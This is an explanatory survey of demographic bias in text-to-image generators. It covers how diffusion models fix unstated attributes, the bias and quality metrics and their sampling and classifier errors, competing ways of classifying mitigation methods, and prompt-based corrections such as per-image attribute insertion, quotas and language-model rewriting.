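# Reducing demographic bias in image generators: prompts, activation steering, model editing and fine-tuning

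## How an image generator fills in what the prompt omits, and how bias is measured

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. No prompt specifies everything in the picture, so the model fills in the rest. "A photo of a CEO", for example, leaves out gender, age and skin colour. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stable Diffusion, an openly available model used in much of this research, drew women in only 6% of its pictures for "CEO". A skew like this across many pictures is demographic bias. It may also affect viewers. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) cites user studies in which skewed images changed people's beliefs about how groups are distributed in the real world.

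Researchers call a prompt neutral if it does not state the attribute under study ("a photo of a doctor") and attribute-specific if it does ("a photo of a male doctor"). Generators have trouble with neutral prompts but handle attribute-specific ones well. When Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, prompted a generator with training captions that stated a gender, the gender in the new picture matched the gender in the training picture 98.4% of the time.

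### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in a series of steps. A separate network, the text encoder, first turns the words of the prompt into vectors called the text embedding. The rest of the system receives the prompt only as this embedding. Common encoders are CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, and T5, which was trained only on text.

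Next the program draws an array of random numbers, the initial noise. This array is smaller than the final picture. It stands for a compressed version of it, the latent, which makes each step cheaper. A denoising network takes the current latent zₜ, the step number t and the text embedding, and predicts which part of the latent is noise. The sampler subtracts some of that prediction and repeats. In the notation of Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, one step is, with small changes of lettering,

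zₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · [zₜ − (βₜ/√(1 − ᾱₜ)) · ε(prompt, zₜ, t)] + σₜ · n

Here ε is the network's prediction, βₜ sets how much noise training mixes in at step t, αₜ is 1 − βₜ, ᾱₜ is the product of all the α values up to t, and n is fresh noise of size σₜ. Training typically uses 1,000 steps, but a fast sampler needs only about 20.

The text enters through the network's cross-attention layers. For each vector c of the text embedding, a layer uses two weight matrices to compute a key, k = Wₖc, and a value, v = Wᵥc. Each region of the image supplies a query. The layer compares the query with every key, converts the results into proportions that sum to one, adds up the values in those proportions, and passes the sum to that region. A region where a face is forming may take in much of the value for "CEO", including any information it carries about suits, age or gender. In the self-attention layers,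 the queries, keys and values all come from the image, so the network can match a jaw in one region to a hairline in another.

Most systems run the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerate the difference:

ε(guided) = ε(empty) + w · [ε(prompt) − ε(empty)]

This is classifier-free guidance, and w is the guidance scale, which the user can change. At w = 1 the formula gives the plain prediction for the prompt. The usual setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 7.5, which makes pictures match the prompt more closely but vary somewhat less. After the last step, a decoder expands the latent into pixels.

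Newer generators change parts of this process. Flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 learn a velocity, the direction in which the latent should move, and follow it from noise to picture. They use a transformer as the denoising network, and in these two models text and image vectors share attention layers. Smith and colleagues consider the sources of bias structurally identical in diffusion and flow matching. Autoregressive generators build a picture from a sequence of tokens, much as a language model builds text. They draw each token at random, with probabilities that depend on the prompt and the tokens so far, so they need no initial noise array. An early token that suggests a beard makes later tokens more likely to depict a male face.

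### Where an unstated attribute becomes fixed

The text embedding can bias the image before the first denoising step. If the encoder places "doctor" closer to "man" than to "woman", that bias carries into every later step. Adding a word or two to the prompt can be enough to produce a bias. Gandikota and colleagues counted 50 men in 100 pictures of a "person" and 88 in 100 of a "successful person", although "successful" names no gender. "A black person" gave 48% men and "a native american person" 96%.

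But a prompt's embedding is the same every time, so pictures generated from it differ because of the noise. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* that a neutral prompt contains no word for gender, so the outcome must originate in the initial noise, which the self-attention layers then turn into a definite gender. That seems right for a single picture, but the counts for "successful person" over many pictures show that the prompt's wording determines how likely the noise is to produce a man or a woman.

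The same researchers compared activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input, for images of men generated from a neutral prompt and images of men generated from a prompt that asked for them. On test data, a simple classifier told the two apart 62% of the time, and 71% of the time in the same comparison for women, where guessing would give 50%. The network therefore represents men and women somewhat differently when the prompt specifies gender, which matters for any correction method that learns "male" from attribute-specific prompts.

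*Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) places gender among the coarse features that become fixed in the first phase of denoising, while the image is still mostly noise. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also treats disparities as something that can emerge during denoising. Zaleska and colleagues, however, could predict the final gender from activations only weakly during the first 15 steps, and much better afterwards. Perhaps the latent already leans toward one gender before a simple classifier can detect it, but this is conjecture.

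Guidance then amplifies the skew. In the ideal case, guidance of strength w samples pictures x in proportion to p(x) · p(prompt | x)ʷ. Suppose the empty prompt yields as many men as women, and "CEO" at w = 1 yields 80% men. Then p(prompt | x) is four times as high for pictures of men as for pictures of women. At w = 2 that ratio is squared to 16, and the share of men rises to 94%. Real samplers only approximate this, but they shift the share in the same direction.

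The decoder comes last. Smith and colleagues suggest that compressing images into latents may discard detail that is rare in the training data, such as particular skin tones or non-Western facial structures, and that the decoder cannot restore it. This loss could shift skin colour but seems unlikely to turn a man into a woman.

### Bias, fairness and the choice of a target

Smith and colleagues use "bias" to mean a measured skew, such as 90% of the pictures showing men. Judging fairness also requires choosing a target. Many studies use equal shares, or demographic parity, which for two genders means 50/50 regardless of the profession's actual makeup. Others use real-world shares, often from US labour statistics. If women make up 30% of a profession, a generator that draws 30% women matches the real-world target exactly but misses the equal-shares target by 20 percentage points. Most generators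 miss both targets. Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 audit by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of the US workforce figures.

Measurement cannot determine which target to adopt. Real-world shares reflect any exclusion that shaped them, and they vary by country. Equal shares avoid these problems but are not meant to describe the profession as it is. Shen and colleagues leave the choice to whoever operates the model, and use 75% young and 25% old people as an example of a target that is neither equal nor based on real-world statistics.

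Deciding whether a model is good enough requires a tolerance as well as a target. Smith and colleagues complain that most of the literature reports a distance from the ideal without stating what distance would be acceptable. Gandikota and colleagues use a tolerance as a stopping rule in their algorithm, which leaves a profession alone once every group's share is within five percentage points of the desired share.

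### How skewed current models are

In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured gender bias in uncorrected versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, a 2025 model from Black Forest Labs. They gave each model the prompt "A photo of the face of a/an {occupation}" for 33 occupations at five guidance scales, and used CLIP to label the gender in each picture. At the worst scale, the share of women differed from 50% by an average of 32.5 points on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 43.0 points on Stable Diffusion 3 and 44.3 points on FLUX.2. For a typical occupation, the FLUX.2 figure means a split of about 94 to 6 between one gender and the other.

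The newer models were more skewed than the old one in these results. The comparison is slightly uneven because the scales ranged from 2.5 to 12.5 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 1 to 5 on FLUX.2. These figures also don't apply to commercial services, which may rewrite a prompt before passing it to the generator.

Measured bias depends on the guidance scale and the wording of the prompt. On FLUX.2, the share of women differed by 15.9 percentage points between guidance scales, so an audit at one scale describes only that scale. Auditing every scale takes a lot of computation because each combination of prompt, scale and random seed needs a complete generation (*Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*). When Seshadri and colleagues varied the wording, they got mostly men from "A portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women from "A photo of an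 attorney at work".

### Do generators amplify the skew in their training data?

Seshadri and colleagues tested the often-repeated claim that image generators exaggerate the imbalances in their training data. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose training pictures and captions are public. For 62 occupations, they compared the percentage of women among generated pictures, G, with the percentage among training pictures whose captions mention the occupation, T. Amplification is |G − 50| − |T − 50|, so a positive number means that the generated pictures are further from balance than the training pictures. The first result was an average of 12.57 points, which looks like strong support for the claim.

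Comparing generated pictures with all the training pictures of an occupation can overstate how much the generator amplifies bias. Women made up 25% of engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones. But people who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Among pictures of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women stated the gender, against 30% for men. Women made up 40% of engineers in training pictures whose captions stated a gender and 10% in those whose captions did not, the same share as in the generated pictures. A neutral prompt resembles a caption that doesn't state a gender, so the proper comparison is with the training pictures captioned that way.

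Correcting for this across all occupations lowered the amplification to 8.66 points. Also choosing captions worded like the prompts lowered it to 4.35. When the researchers used the training captions themselves as prompts, 0.68 points remained, or 2.05 for captions that don't state a gender. Oddly, Smith and colleagues still list the engineer (25% against 10%) as an example of amplification.

Some of the effect survives, then, and guidance offers one explanation for it. Seshadri and colleagues worked at a fixed guidance scale. Kim and colleagues varied it, and split the total bias into two parts:

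total bias = (share at scale w − share at a reference scale) + (share at the reference scale − target)

The first bracket is guidance bias and the second is model bias. On FLUX.2, raising the guidance scale increased the share of the real-world majority gender in 96.2% of the cases where that majority is male, but in only 39.6% of the cases where it is female. The paper attributes this asymmetry to the empty prompt, which produces more women than men in these models, because guidance moves the image away from what the empty prompt produces. The turning point on FLUX.2 was 63% women, so raising the scale tends to shift an occupation that starts at 55% women towards men.

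The two results use different baselines. Stable Diffusion adds little skew compared with training pictures that have matching captions. But a short neutral prompt at an ordinary guidance scale still produces a larger share of the majority group than the training pictures as a whole contain, and correction methods address this second gap.

### Three bias scores

Shen and colleagues use the average pairwise difference. For K groups with shares f₁ to f_K, it is the sum of |fᵢ − fⱼ| over all pairs of groups, divided by the number of pairs, K(K − 1)/2. With 90% men and 10% women, there is only one pair, so the score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

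Gandikota and colleagues use the relative deviation from the desired share, |desired − actual| / desired. For women in the same example, this is (0.5 − 0.1)/0.5, again 0.8. The two scores always agree when there are two groups and an equal target. With other targets, the relative deviation can differ between the groups. If the target is 25% women and the model draws 10% women, the deviation is 0.6 for women and 0.2 for men.

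Both Zaleska and colleagues and d'Audiffret and colleagues report fairness discrepancy (FD), the straight-line distance between the target shares and the measured shares. For the 90/10 split and a 50/50 target, FD is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57.

| Score | 90/10 split, target 50/50 | Every picture in one of two groups | Every picture in one of four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pairwise difference | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
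| Relative deviation | 0.8 | 1 | 1 for an absent group, 3 for the group present |
| FD | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

The last two columns, with equal shares as the target, matter when comparing scores. Shen and colleagues report pairwise scores for unmodified Stable Diffusion of 0.67 for gender, 0.42 for four racial groups and 0.21 for the eight combinations of gender and race. The score cannot exceed 0.5 with four groups or 0.25 with eight, so 0.42 and 0.21 are both 84% of the worst possible result.

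Comparable scores agree fairly well. Gandikota and colleagues also found 0.67 for gender, a split of about five to one, using a different list of 35 professions. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has an FD of 0.564 for gender, close to a 90/10 split, but that test covered only four occupations: doctor, firefighter, nurse and receptionist. All these tests compute a score for each prompt and then average the scores. Pooling the images first would let male firefighters cancel out female nurses, so a heavily stereotyped model could appear balanced.

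### Errors from small samples and from classifiers

Even a perfectly balanced generator usually scores above zero, because each test samples a limited number of pictures. Shen and colleagues judge gender from 60 pictures per prompt. If each picture is equally likely to show either gender, the split will rarely be exactly 30 to 30, and the expected pairwise difference is about √(2/(60π)), or 0.10. About one test in twenty will give 0.27 or more, which means a split of 38 to 22 or worse. Averaging over many occupations does not lower the expected score, because absolute differences cannot cancel. The expected score is lower in their other tests, at about 0.06 for race with 80 pictures and 0.03 for the eight combinations with 160. Zaleska and colleagues use 500 pictures per prompt, which gives an expected FD of about 0.025 for gender.

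Sampling error also affects tolerances, so a pass mark means little without a sample size. If a test requires a result within five points of 50%, a perfectly balanced model would fail more than a third of the time with 60 pictures and about one time in nine with 250.

Measuring bias also requires labeling the people in the images. Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) reviewed 36 works in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* and found that most rely on automatic labels, often from CLIP or from FairFace, a classifier for gender, age and race. These tools classify people by appearance, which is not the same as gender identity. Only 6 of the 36 works went beyond two genders. Racial categories also vary between studies. Shen and colleagues merged White, Middle Eastern and Latino faces into one class because classifiers could not separate them reliably. Gandikota and colleagues considered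 racial labels so error-prone that they reported no racial percentages.

Even a good classifier distorts the score. Seshadri and colleagues cite an accuracy above 95% for CLIP on gender, so an error rate of 5% is realistic. Suppose it is 5% in both directions and the true share of women is 10%. The classifier correctly labels 95% of the women, who make up 9.5% of all images, and mislabels 5% of the men as women, which adds another 4.5%. The measured share is therefore 14%, and the pairwise score drops from 0.8 to 0.72. Equal errors in both directions always make a biased model look more balanced than it is. If both error rates are known, one can solve for the true share, which here is (0.14 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.10. d'Audiffret and colleagues apply CLEAM, a published correction for classifier error, to their FD values where they have labels to calibrate it.

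### Measuring what a correction does to the picture

A method could reach perfect balance by producing ugly pictures, or pictures of the wrong thing, so studies report other scores alongside bias. One is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated pictures with a reference set. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of features, and FID measures how much the mean and covariance of those features differ between the two sets, so a lower score is better. The score depends heavily on the reference set. Unmodified Stable Diffusion scores 14.5 when Gandikota and colleagues use everyday photographs as the reference, and 120 when Zaleska and colleagues compare 2,000 pictures with a collection of portraits. A change in gender shares can also raise or lower FID with no change in quality, so Kim and colleagues and d'Audiffret and colleagues adjust their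 reference sets to the target shares in some or all of their tests.

CLIP-T is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the prompt and its vector for the picture. A higher score means a better match. These scores, too, can be compared only within one test. Shen and colleagues report 0.39 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, while Zaleska and colleagues report 0.62 using a different version of CLIP and different prompts.

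CLIP-I compares the corrected picture with the unmodified model's picture for the same prompt. Shen and colleagues also hold the initial noise fixed and measure similarity a second time with features from DINO, a network trained on pictures without text. High similarity means that background, pose and style have stayed much the same. But a method that changes nothing would score 1, and the score has to fall when a method replaces a man with a woman, even if the target requires that change.

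## How the methods are classified

Two properties are enough to classify most methods for correcting a skewed generator. The first is whether the method changes the prompt, the text embedding, the activations, the denoising updates or the weights. The second is whether the change is stored in the weights or made again for each image.

Fine-tuning trains the weights further, so its effect lasts. Shen and colleagues, for example, train with a loss that measures how far the mix of groups in the generated images is from a target distribution. Model editing also has a lasting effect, but it changes selected weights directly. Gandikota and colleagues calculate new cross-attention weights from a formula (a closed-form edit). An activation intervention changes only the activations for the current image, not the weights. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) draws a group at random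 for each image and adds a vector for that group to the output of the cross-attention layers. Prompt engineering changes only the words of the prompt. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, have a language model rewrite "a doctor" into variants such as "a doctor with dark skin". The variant for group i is used for about qᵢN of N images, where qᵢ is that group's target share.

Two other families also intervene each time an image is generated. One edits the text embedding. *FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) multiplies it by a matrix that suppresses directions linked to gender or race. The other, guidance, corrects the denoising updates. In *Fair Diffusion* (2023), a user supplies fairness instructions as text that steer the picture as it forms. Retraining on curated data differs from all of these methods because it builds a new generator instead of correcting a finished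 one. This requires the whole training set and computing resources that few groups have.

Corrections made by fine-tuning or model editing are stored in the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets them. A per-image correction runs in the surrounding program, so a user who runs the bare model loses it, but the operator can adapt it to the prompt. For example, Gaintseva and colleagues check at the first denoising step whether the prompt already states the demographic attribute, and leave the image alone if it does.

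Later fine-tuning can undo even lasting changes to a model. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) tested whether edits made to Stable Diffusion and FLUX with two techniques survived three common kinds of fine-tuning. It concluded that developers need to repeat beneficial edits after fine-tuning. The closed-form edits of Gandikota and colleagues survived better than edits made with ReFACT, the other technique.

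The boundary between the two kinds of change is also partly a matter of bookkeeping. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the text reaches the denoising network only as keys Wₖc and values Wᵥc. Suppose a method multiplies each embedding vector c by a fixed matrix M, as FairImagen does in its main step. Then

Wₖ(Mc) = (WₖM)c

and the same holds for the values. An operator could store WₖM and WᵥM as new weights, leave the embeddings alone and get the same keys and values. But the stored version would act on every prompt, including "a male doctor" and the empty prompt that guidance uses, whereas the per-image version can skip either. And an operator can't store a random choice of group this way, because the correction differs from one picture to the next.

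### Four published schemes

Wan and colleagues divide the methods by whether they change the model's weights. "Model weight refinement" covers fine-tuning, parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which trains only a small number of parameters) and model editing. "Inference-time and data approaches" covers prompts, guidance, data augmentation and a method that picks starting latents far apart to get more varied images. This split is useful to a developer deciding whether to release a new version of a model.

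This classification is less useful to someone who has no access to the model. Anyone can edit a prompt, but Fair Diffusion needs access to the model's internals, which, as Nizam and Davis point out, makes it impractical for users of a closed service. Data augmentation also seems misplaced. The survey's one example, by Esposito and colleagues, fine-tunes a generator on varied synthetic pictures, which does change the weights, and the survey also lists this work under fine-tuning.

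Smith and colleagues sort methods into four groups by where they act in the pipeline: prompt engineering, model realignment (fine-tuning and weight edits), embedding manipulation and diffusion guidance. This makes it easy to match a method to a suspected source of bias. For example, if the text encoder seems to be skewed, correcting the embedding is a natural choice.

However, the scheme has no category for activation steering, which affects how it handles a 2024 method by Li and colleagues. Zaleska and colleagues correctly describe the method as finding directions in the U-Net bottleneck, the narrowest middle layer of the denoising network. Smith and colleagues list it among methods that add a signal to the text embedding, and Fu and colleagues describe it as subtracting the embeddings of paired prompts. Both of these descriptions place the intervention in the wrong part of the generator.

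Fu and colleagues use three types, prompt-based, fine-tuning and post-hoc editing, and give each a tick or a cross on eight criteria such as computational cost, human effort and strength of bias reduction. For a practitioner, this is the most directly useful of the schemes. But the types are so broad that some of the marks mislead:

- Post-hoc editing gets a tick for working with black-box models, meaning models whose internals the user cannot reach. FairImagen itself runs on a modified Stable Diffusion 3 pipeline that accepts embeddings from outside, which a typical closed service would not allow.
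- Prompt-based methods get a cross for strong bias reduction. Yet in their own experiments, Fu and colleagues treat a separate prompt for each group as the upper bound on performance. The cross fits another member of the same family better, the bare instruction "Please avoid gender bias."
- Fine-tuning gets a cross for low computational cost, and closed-form edits share it because Fu and colleagues count them as fine-tuning. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* describes model editing as low-cost.

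Zaleska and colleagues use only two groups, fine-tuning and activation steering. They leave out prompting and discuss closed-form edits separately, as work on where a model stores its concepts. These omissions matter less for their purpose, which is to choose layers. They rank layers by how accurately a simple classifier can predict an attribute from the activations, then fine-tune or steer the best ones. Since the same layers can take either a lasting change or a per-image one, there is good reason to classify where a method acts separately from how long its effect lasts.

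*Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates fine-tuning on curated data from a second group that contains both guidance and model editing. The second group therefore combines guidance, which has to be applied again for each image, with editing, which changes the model's weights.

None of these schemes classifies methods by how they reach the right mix of groups. Nizam and Davis fix a quota for each group in advance. Gaintseva and colleagues draw a group independently for each picture. Shen and colleagues, like Gandikota and colleagues, change the model's weights until the initial noise leads to each group about as often as they want. Parihar and colleagues balance a whole batch of pictures together, so according to Gaintseva and colleagues their method cannot correct a single image. In a set of ten pictures, an even quota gives five men and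 five women if the model follows the prompts, while independent draws at even odds give that split only about a quarter of the time.

### Methods that different papers place differently

Several well-known methods are classified differently from paper to paper, and sometimes within one paper. The last column of the table gives the answers to the two questions from the start of this section.

| Method | Wan and colleagues | Fu and colleagues | Smith and colleagues | What changes, and for how long |
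|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Diffusion | Guided generation | Prompt-based; post-hoc editing | Prompt engineering; diffusion guidance | Denoising updates, per image |
| ITI-GEN | Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | Fine-tuning; post-hoc editing | Embedding manipulation | Text embedding, per image |
| Trained prefix (Eunji Kim and colleagues, 2023) | Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | Prompt-based; fine-tuning | Prompt engineering; embedding manipulation | Text embedding, per image |
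| Fair Mapping | Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Embedding manipulation | Text embedding, per image |
| Closed-form edits | Model editing | Fine-tuning | Model realignment | Weights, lasting |

Guidance is a better label for Fair Diffusion than prompting. The user writes its instructions in words, but supplies them separately from the prompt, "without touching the input prompt" (*Fair Diffusion*). Gaintseva and colleagues put the method under fine-tuning, which they define as adapting the model's parameters. By that definition this is wrong, since Fair Diffusion works on an already trained model at the moment of use, without changing its parameters.

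*ITI-GEN* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is harder to classify. It learns a few extra vectors, or tokens, from reference pictures and appends them to the prompt. For gender, it learns one from pictures of men and one from pictures of women, as *Reproducibility Study of "ITI-GEN"* (2024) explains. Zhang and colleagues state that their method "requires no model fine-tuning", but Wan and colleagues list it under weight refinement.

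The disagreement comes from the term "parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Machine-learning researchers often apply it to any method that trains a few parameters and freezes the rest, which includes learned tokens. But Wan and colleagues place the term under weight refinement, a category they reserve for methods that adjust the model's weights, so learned tokens do not fit there. Nizam and Davis adopt the same two-way division but move ITI-GEN to the inference-time side, while noting that it needs its own training step.

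Whether a method needs training is separate from whether it changes the model's weights, and all four combinations exist. Shen and colleagues use training to change the weights, while a closed-form edit changes them without training. ITI-GEN trains tokens without changing the weights, and a hand-written prompt requires neither training nor weight changes. The need for training still matters in practice because it requires resources. ITI-GEN, for example, needs dozens of reference images for each category, although the resulting tokens also work with prompts that were not part of the training.

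LoRA, the technique Shen and colleagues use, belongs with the weight changes, even though an operator can keep its trained file separate and detach it. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin trained matrices. While the file is attached, the layer behaves as if someone had rewritten its weights, and an operator can add BA to W once and discard the file. A learned token is also stored in a small trained file beside a frozen model, but it only lengthens the input and leaves every weight matrix unchanged.

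Fair Mapping, a small trained network between the text encoder and the rest of the generator, is also a borderline case. It changes the embedding but not the original weights. If the network is linear throughout, however, an operator could merge it into the key and value matrices, as with M above.

In one case the disagreement is about what a method does rather than what to call its category. Wan and colleagues describe work by He and colleagues as guidance, while Zaleska and colleagues describe it as fine-tuning. Comparing the model's weights before and after the procedure would settle this.

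### The same families in language models

Researchers who work on bias in language models use most of the same families. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods by whether they change the data or prompts, the training, the way a trained model generates text, or the finished text. It groups learned prompt tokens with ordinary prompts because the original parameters stay frozen, the reverse of Wan and colleagues' choice. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) compares activation interventions, model editing and prompting, and describes editing as a middle ground between retraining and methods that act only at inference. *Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) compares steering vectors on one language model with prompting, LoRA fine-tuning and a method in which the model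 screens its own answers for bias. Steering did best on eight of nine social categories in BBQ, a question set that also supplied its training examples, while fine-tuning did best on all three categories tested in StereoSet, a benchmark of stereotyped sentences.

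## Prompt engineering

Users of a closed image service can change little except the prompt. Its wording matters a good deal, because generators follow a stated gender or skin colour far more reliably than they vary an unstated one. The three common methods are appending a general statement about fairness, inserting a specific attribute for each picture, and having a language model rewrite the prompt.

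### Appending a general statement

Adding a general statement about fairness to the prompt goes back to *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* (Bansal, Yin and colleagues, 2022). The paper took neutral prompts such as "a photo of a doctor" and added an "ethical intervention" such as "if all individuals can be a doctor irrespective of their gender". This wording names no group, so the generator has to turn a moral statement into a varied set of pictures.

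The researchers tested three generators of the time and scored gender imbalance by the average pairwise difference (0 for equal numbers of each gender, 1 for a single gender), weighting each profession by the number of people counted. The statement lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.71 on Stable Diffusion, roughly from a 92/8 split to 86/14. The score fell from 0.68 to 0.43 on minDALL·E and from 0.90 to 0.80 on DALL·E-mini.

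The control statements make these gains harder to interpret. Bansal and colleagues also tried additions unrelated to gender, such as "if compassion is the basis of morality", which lowered DALL·E-mini's score to 0.71, further than the gender statement did. When people instead of CLIP labelled Stable Diffusion's doctors and police officers, the score fell to 0.53 with "if honesty is the best policy" but only to 0.68 with the gender statement. This may be noise, since it covers only two professions, or any odd extra clause may change what the generator usually draws. The meaning does seem to matter in some cases. Without "irrespective of their gender" in the gender statement, DALL·E-mini went back to male police officers and to women wearing makeup.

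The technique also had side effects. On Stable Diffusion, the number of good pictures per profession fell from 8.5 to 3 out of 9. The generator often drew several people at once, and the score excludes pictures that annotators could not assign to one group. For police officers, it overshot and drew more women than men. Bansal and colleagues write that they do not present the technique as an effective way to reduce bias in practice.

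### Inserting an attribute for each picture

A more direct procedure names the group:

1. Check whether the prompt asks for a person and leaves the attribute open.
2. Draw a group from the target distribution, for example "female" with probability 0.5.
3. Insert the word, so that "a photo of a doctor" becomes "a photo of a female doctor".
4. Generate one picture, then draw again for the next.

A word list can catch "male" or "Black" at step 1, but it misses prompts that only imply the attribute, such as "a bride" or "the Founding Fathers". Some later methods check the generator's activations for the attribute instead.

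Step 2 matches the target only on average over many requests. Suppose a service shows four pictures per request and chooses the gender in each one independently, with equal odds for men and women. The chance that all four show the same gender is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, so on average one request in eight still returns only men or only women. A fixed quota of two men and two women per request prevents this.

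Rounding quotas to whole images can exclude small groups. If a group's target share is 5.8%, its quota in a batch of four is 0.23 images, which rounds to zero every time, so the group never appears. Drawing each image's group independently would include at least one member in about 21% of batches. Carrying the count over from one batch to the next fixes the problem with quotas.

In *DebiasPI*, Bonna, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a counter of this kind for DALL·E 3, intended for newsroom editors who cannot retrain a commercial model. They asked for pictures to go with 200 invented headlines about career success. With no correction, 98.5% of the people were men. The share fell to 71% when the prompt offered a choice of male or female, and to 56% when it asked for an even split. They call this moderately successful. The result may be better than that, since 200 tosses of a fair coin would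 give a split at least as uneven about one time in ten. Balancing nine racial groups was clearly harder. Southeast Asian, Indigenous and Pacific Islander people remained rare even when the prompt asked for equal shares.

DebiasPI starts with the desired number of pictures for each group. Each time the generator picks a group, the program lowers that group's count by one. When a count reaches zero, the prompt excludes that group. Asked for 45 women and 5 men, it produced exactly that, and a separate classifier confirmed the result. The counter has no effect until a group's count reaches zero, so the early pictures still reflect the generator's bias, and an editor who stops halfway gets a skewed set. Splitting the job into small batches, each with its own quota, reduces the problem.

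Even a perfect quota controls only the prompts, and the images may not match it. Bonna and colleagues gave DALL·E 3 a target weighted heavily towards light skin, but none of its images showed the four lightest shades on the ten-point Monk skin tone scale. The added words also changed the composition. When prompts listed race, or gender and race, 93 of 200 images had two panels, showing before and after success. Skin tone differed between the panels in 14 of these, and the successful person always had the lighter skin.

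### Having a language model rewrite the request

In this procedure, the service sends the user's words to a language model together with standing instructions, called the system prompt. The language model returns a longer description, which may specify who appears in the picture, and the generator draws from that. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), early testers received pictures of mostly white, young and female people, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's rewriting to describe a wider range of people when the user had not specified who should appear.

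Unlike a random draw, a language model can take context into account, but it can also make unwanted changes. Early versions changed details that users had specified, added people to scenes without any, and gave human traits to nonhuman things. An attribute meant for one person could also appear in another. In a concert scene, when the prompt described the guitarist as Asian but did not specify the violinist's race, the violinist tended to look Asian too.

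OpenAI scored several configurations on how well the rewritten prompts met its internal guidelines. The untuned system scored 60.8, and a version with tuned instructions scored 64.0. A second rewriting pass by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 raised the score to 77.1. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, citing speed and user experience as well as performance.

Rewriting can also introduce bias. Many recent generators have a built-in language model that reads the prompt and has its own system prompt. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared four such generators with four that lack a language model, and found more skew in those that have one. Long descriptions written by a language model also produced more skewed pictures than prompts that only named an occupation. They then tried several corrections on two of the generators. The scores are FD values rescaled to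 0–1 and averaged over gender, age, ethnicity and appearance.

| Correction | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| System prompt removed | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instruction as system prompt | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| User's prompt rewritten | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| New system prompt written for each request (FairPro) | 0.804 | 0.746 |

The fixed instruction made both generators slightly worse. Rewriting the user's prompt barely helped, and one example suggests why: "A doctor" became "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", where "diverse" describes the settings, not the doctor. Park and colleagues' method, FairPro, first prompts the built-in language model to identify stereotypes the request is likely to trigger. The model then writes a system prompt that calls for variety only in what the user didn't specify. This adds 5% to the running time on Qwen-Image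 and 23% on SANA1.5.

FairPro did best, but its score of 0.746 still indicates a strong skew. A perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.3 in this test, because a sample of only ten pictures per prompt is usually uneven by chance. None of these corrections specifies which group each picture should show, which is probably why so much of the skew remains.

### Target-based prompting

Nizam and Davis combine a language model with quotas. The user chooses a target, such as equal shares, or statistics for one country or for the world. GPT-4o then returns a list of groups with their shares, its sources and a confidence score. From these the program sets the quotas and the group prompts ("a doctor who is Asian"), and it logs everything. Their example for doctors is 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. With 50 pictures, their rules give these quotas:

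| Group | Shares as returned | Equal shares | Halfway between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 27 | 13 | 20 |
| Asian | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Black | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Other | 10 | 12 | 11 |

Some prompts, such as "a happy person", have no usable statistics. The language model must then return a confidence of zero, and the program falls back on equal shares of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The user can set a different fallback.

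The main experiment used Realistic Vision, a version of Stable Diffusion. The prompts covered 30 occupations and 6 other descriptions, with 50 pictures generated for each prompt and setting. Software measured the skin colour of each face. Without correction, skin types V and VI made up under 2% of the people in high-status occupations such as judge and surgeon, and over 48% in low-status ones such as janitor and farm worker. When the target was equal shares, the figure for high-status occupations rose to 30%.

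Nizam and Davis score results by alignment error, Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)², where pᵢ is the measured share of a group and qᵢ its target share. They use three bins (light, medium and dark), each with a target of one third. The average error fell from 0.129 to 0.030, which are the errors that splits of about 63/19/19 and 47/26/26 would give. The error also fell on SDXL Turbo (0.147 to 0.013), Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.039 to 0.012) and DALL·E 2 (0.029 to 0.007). The DALL·E 2 result matters most here because the model is closed.

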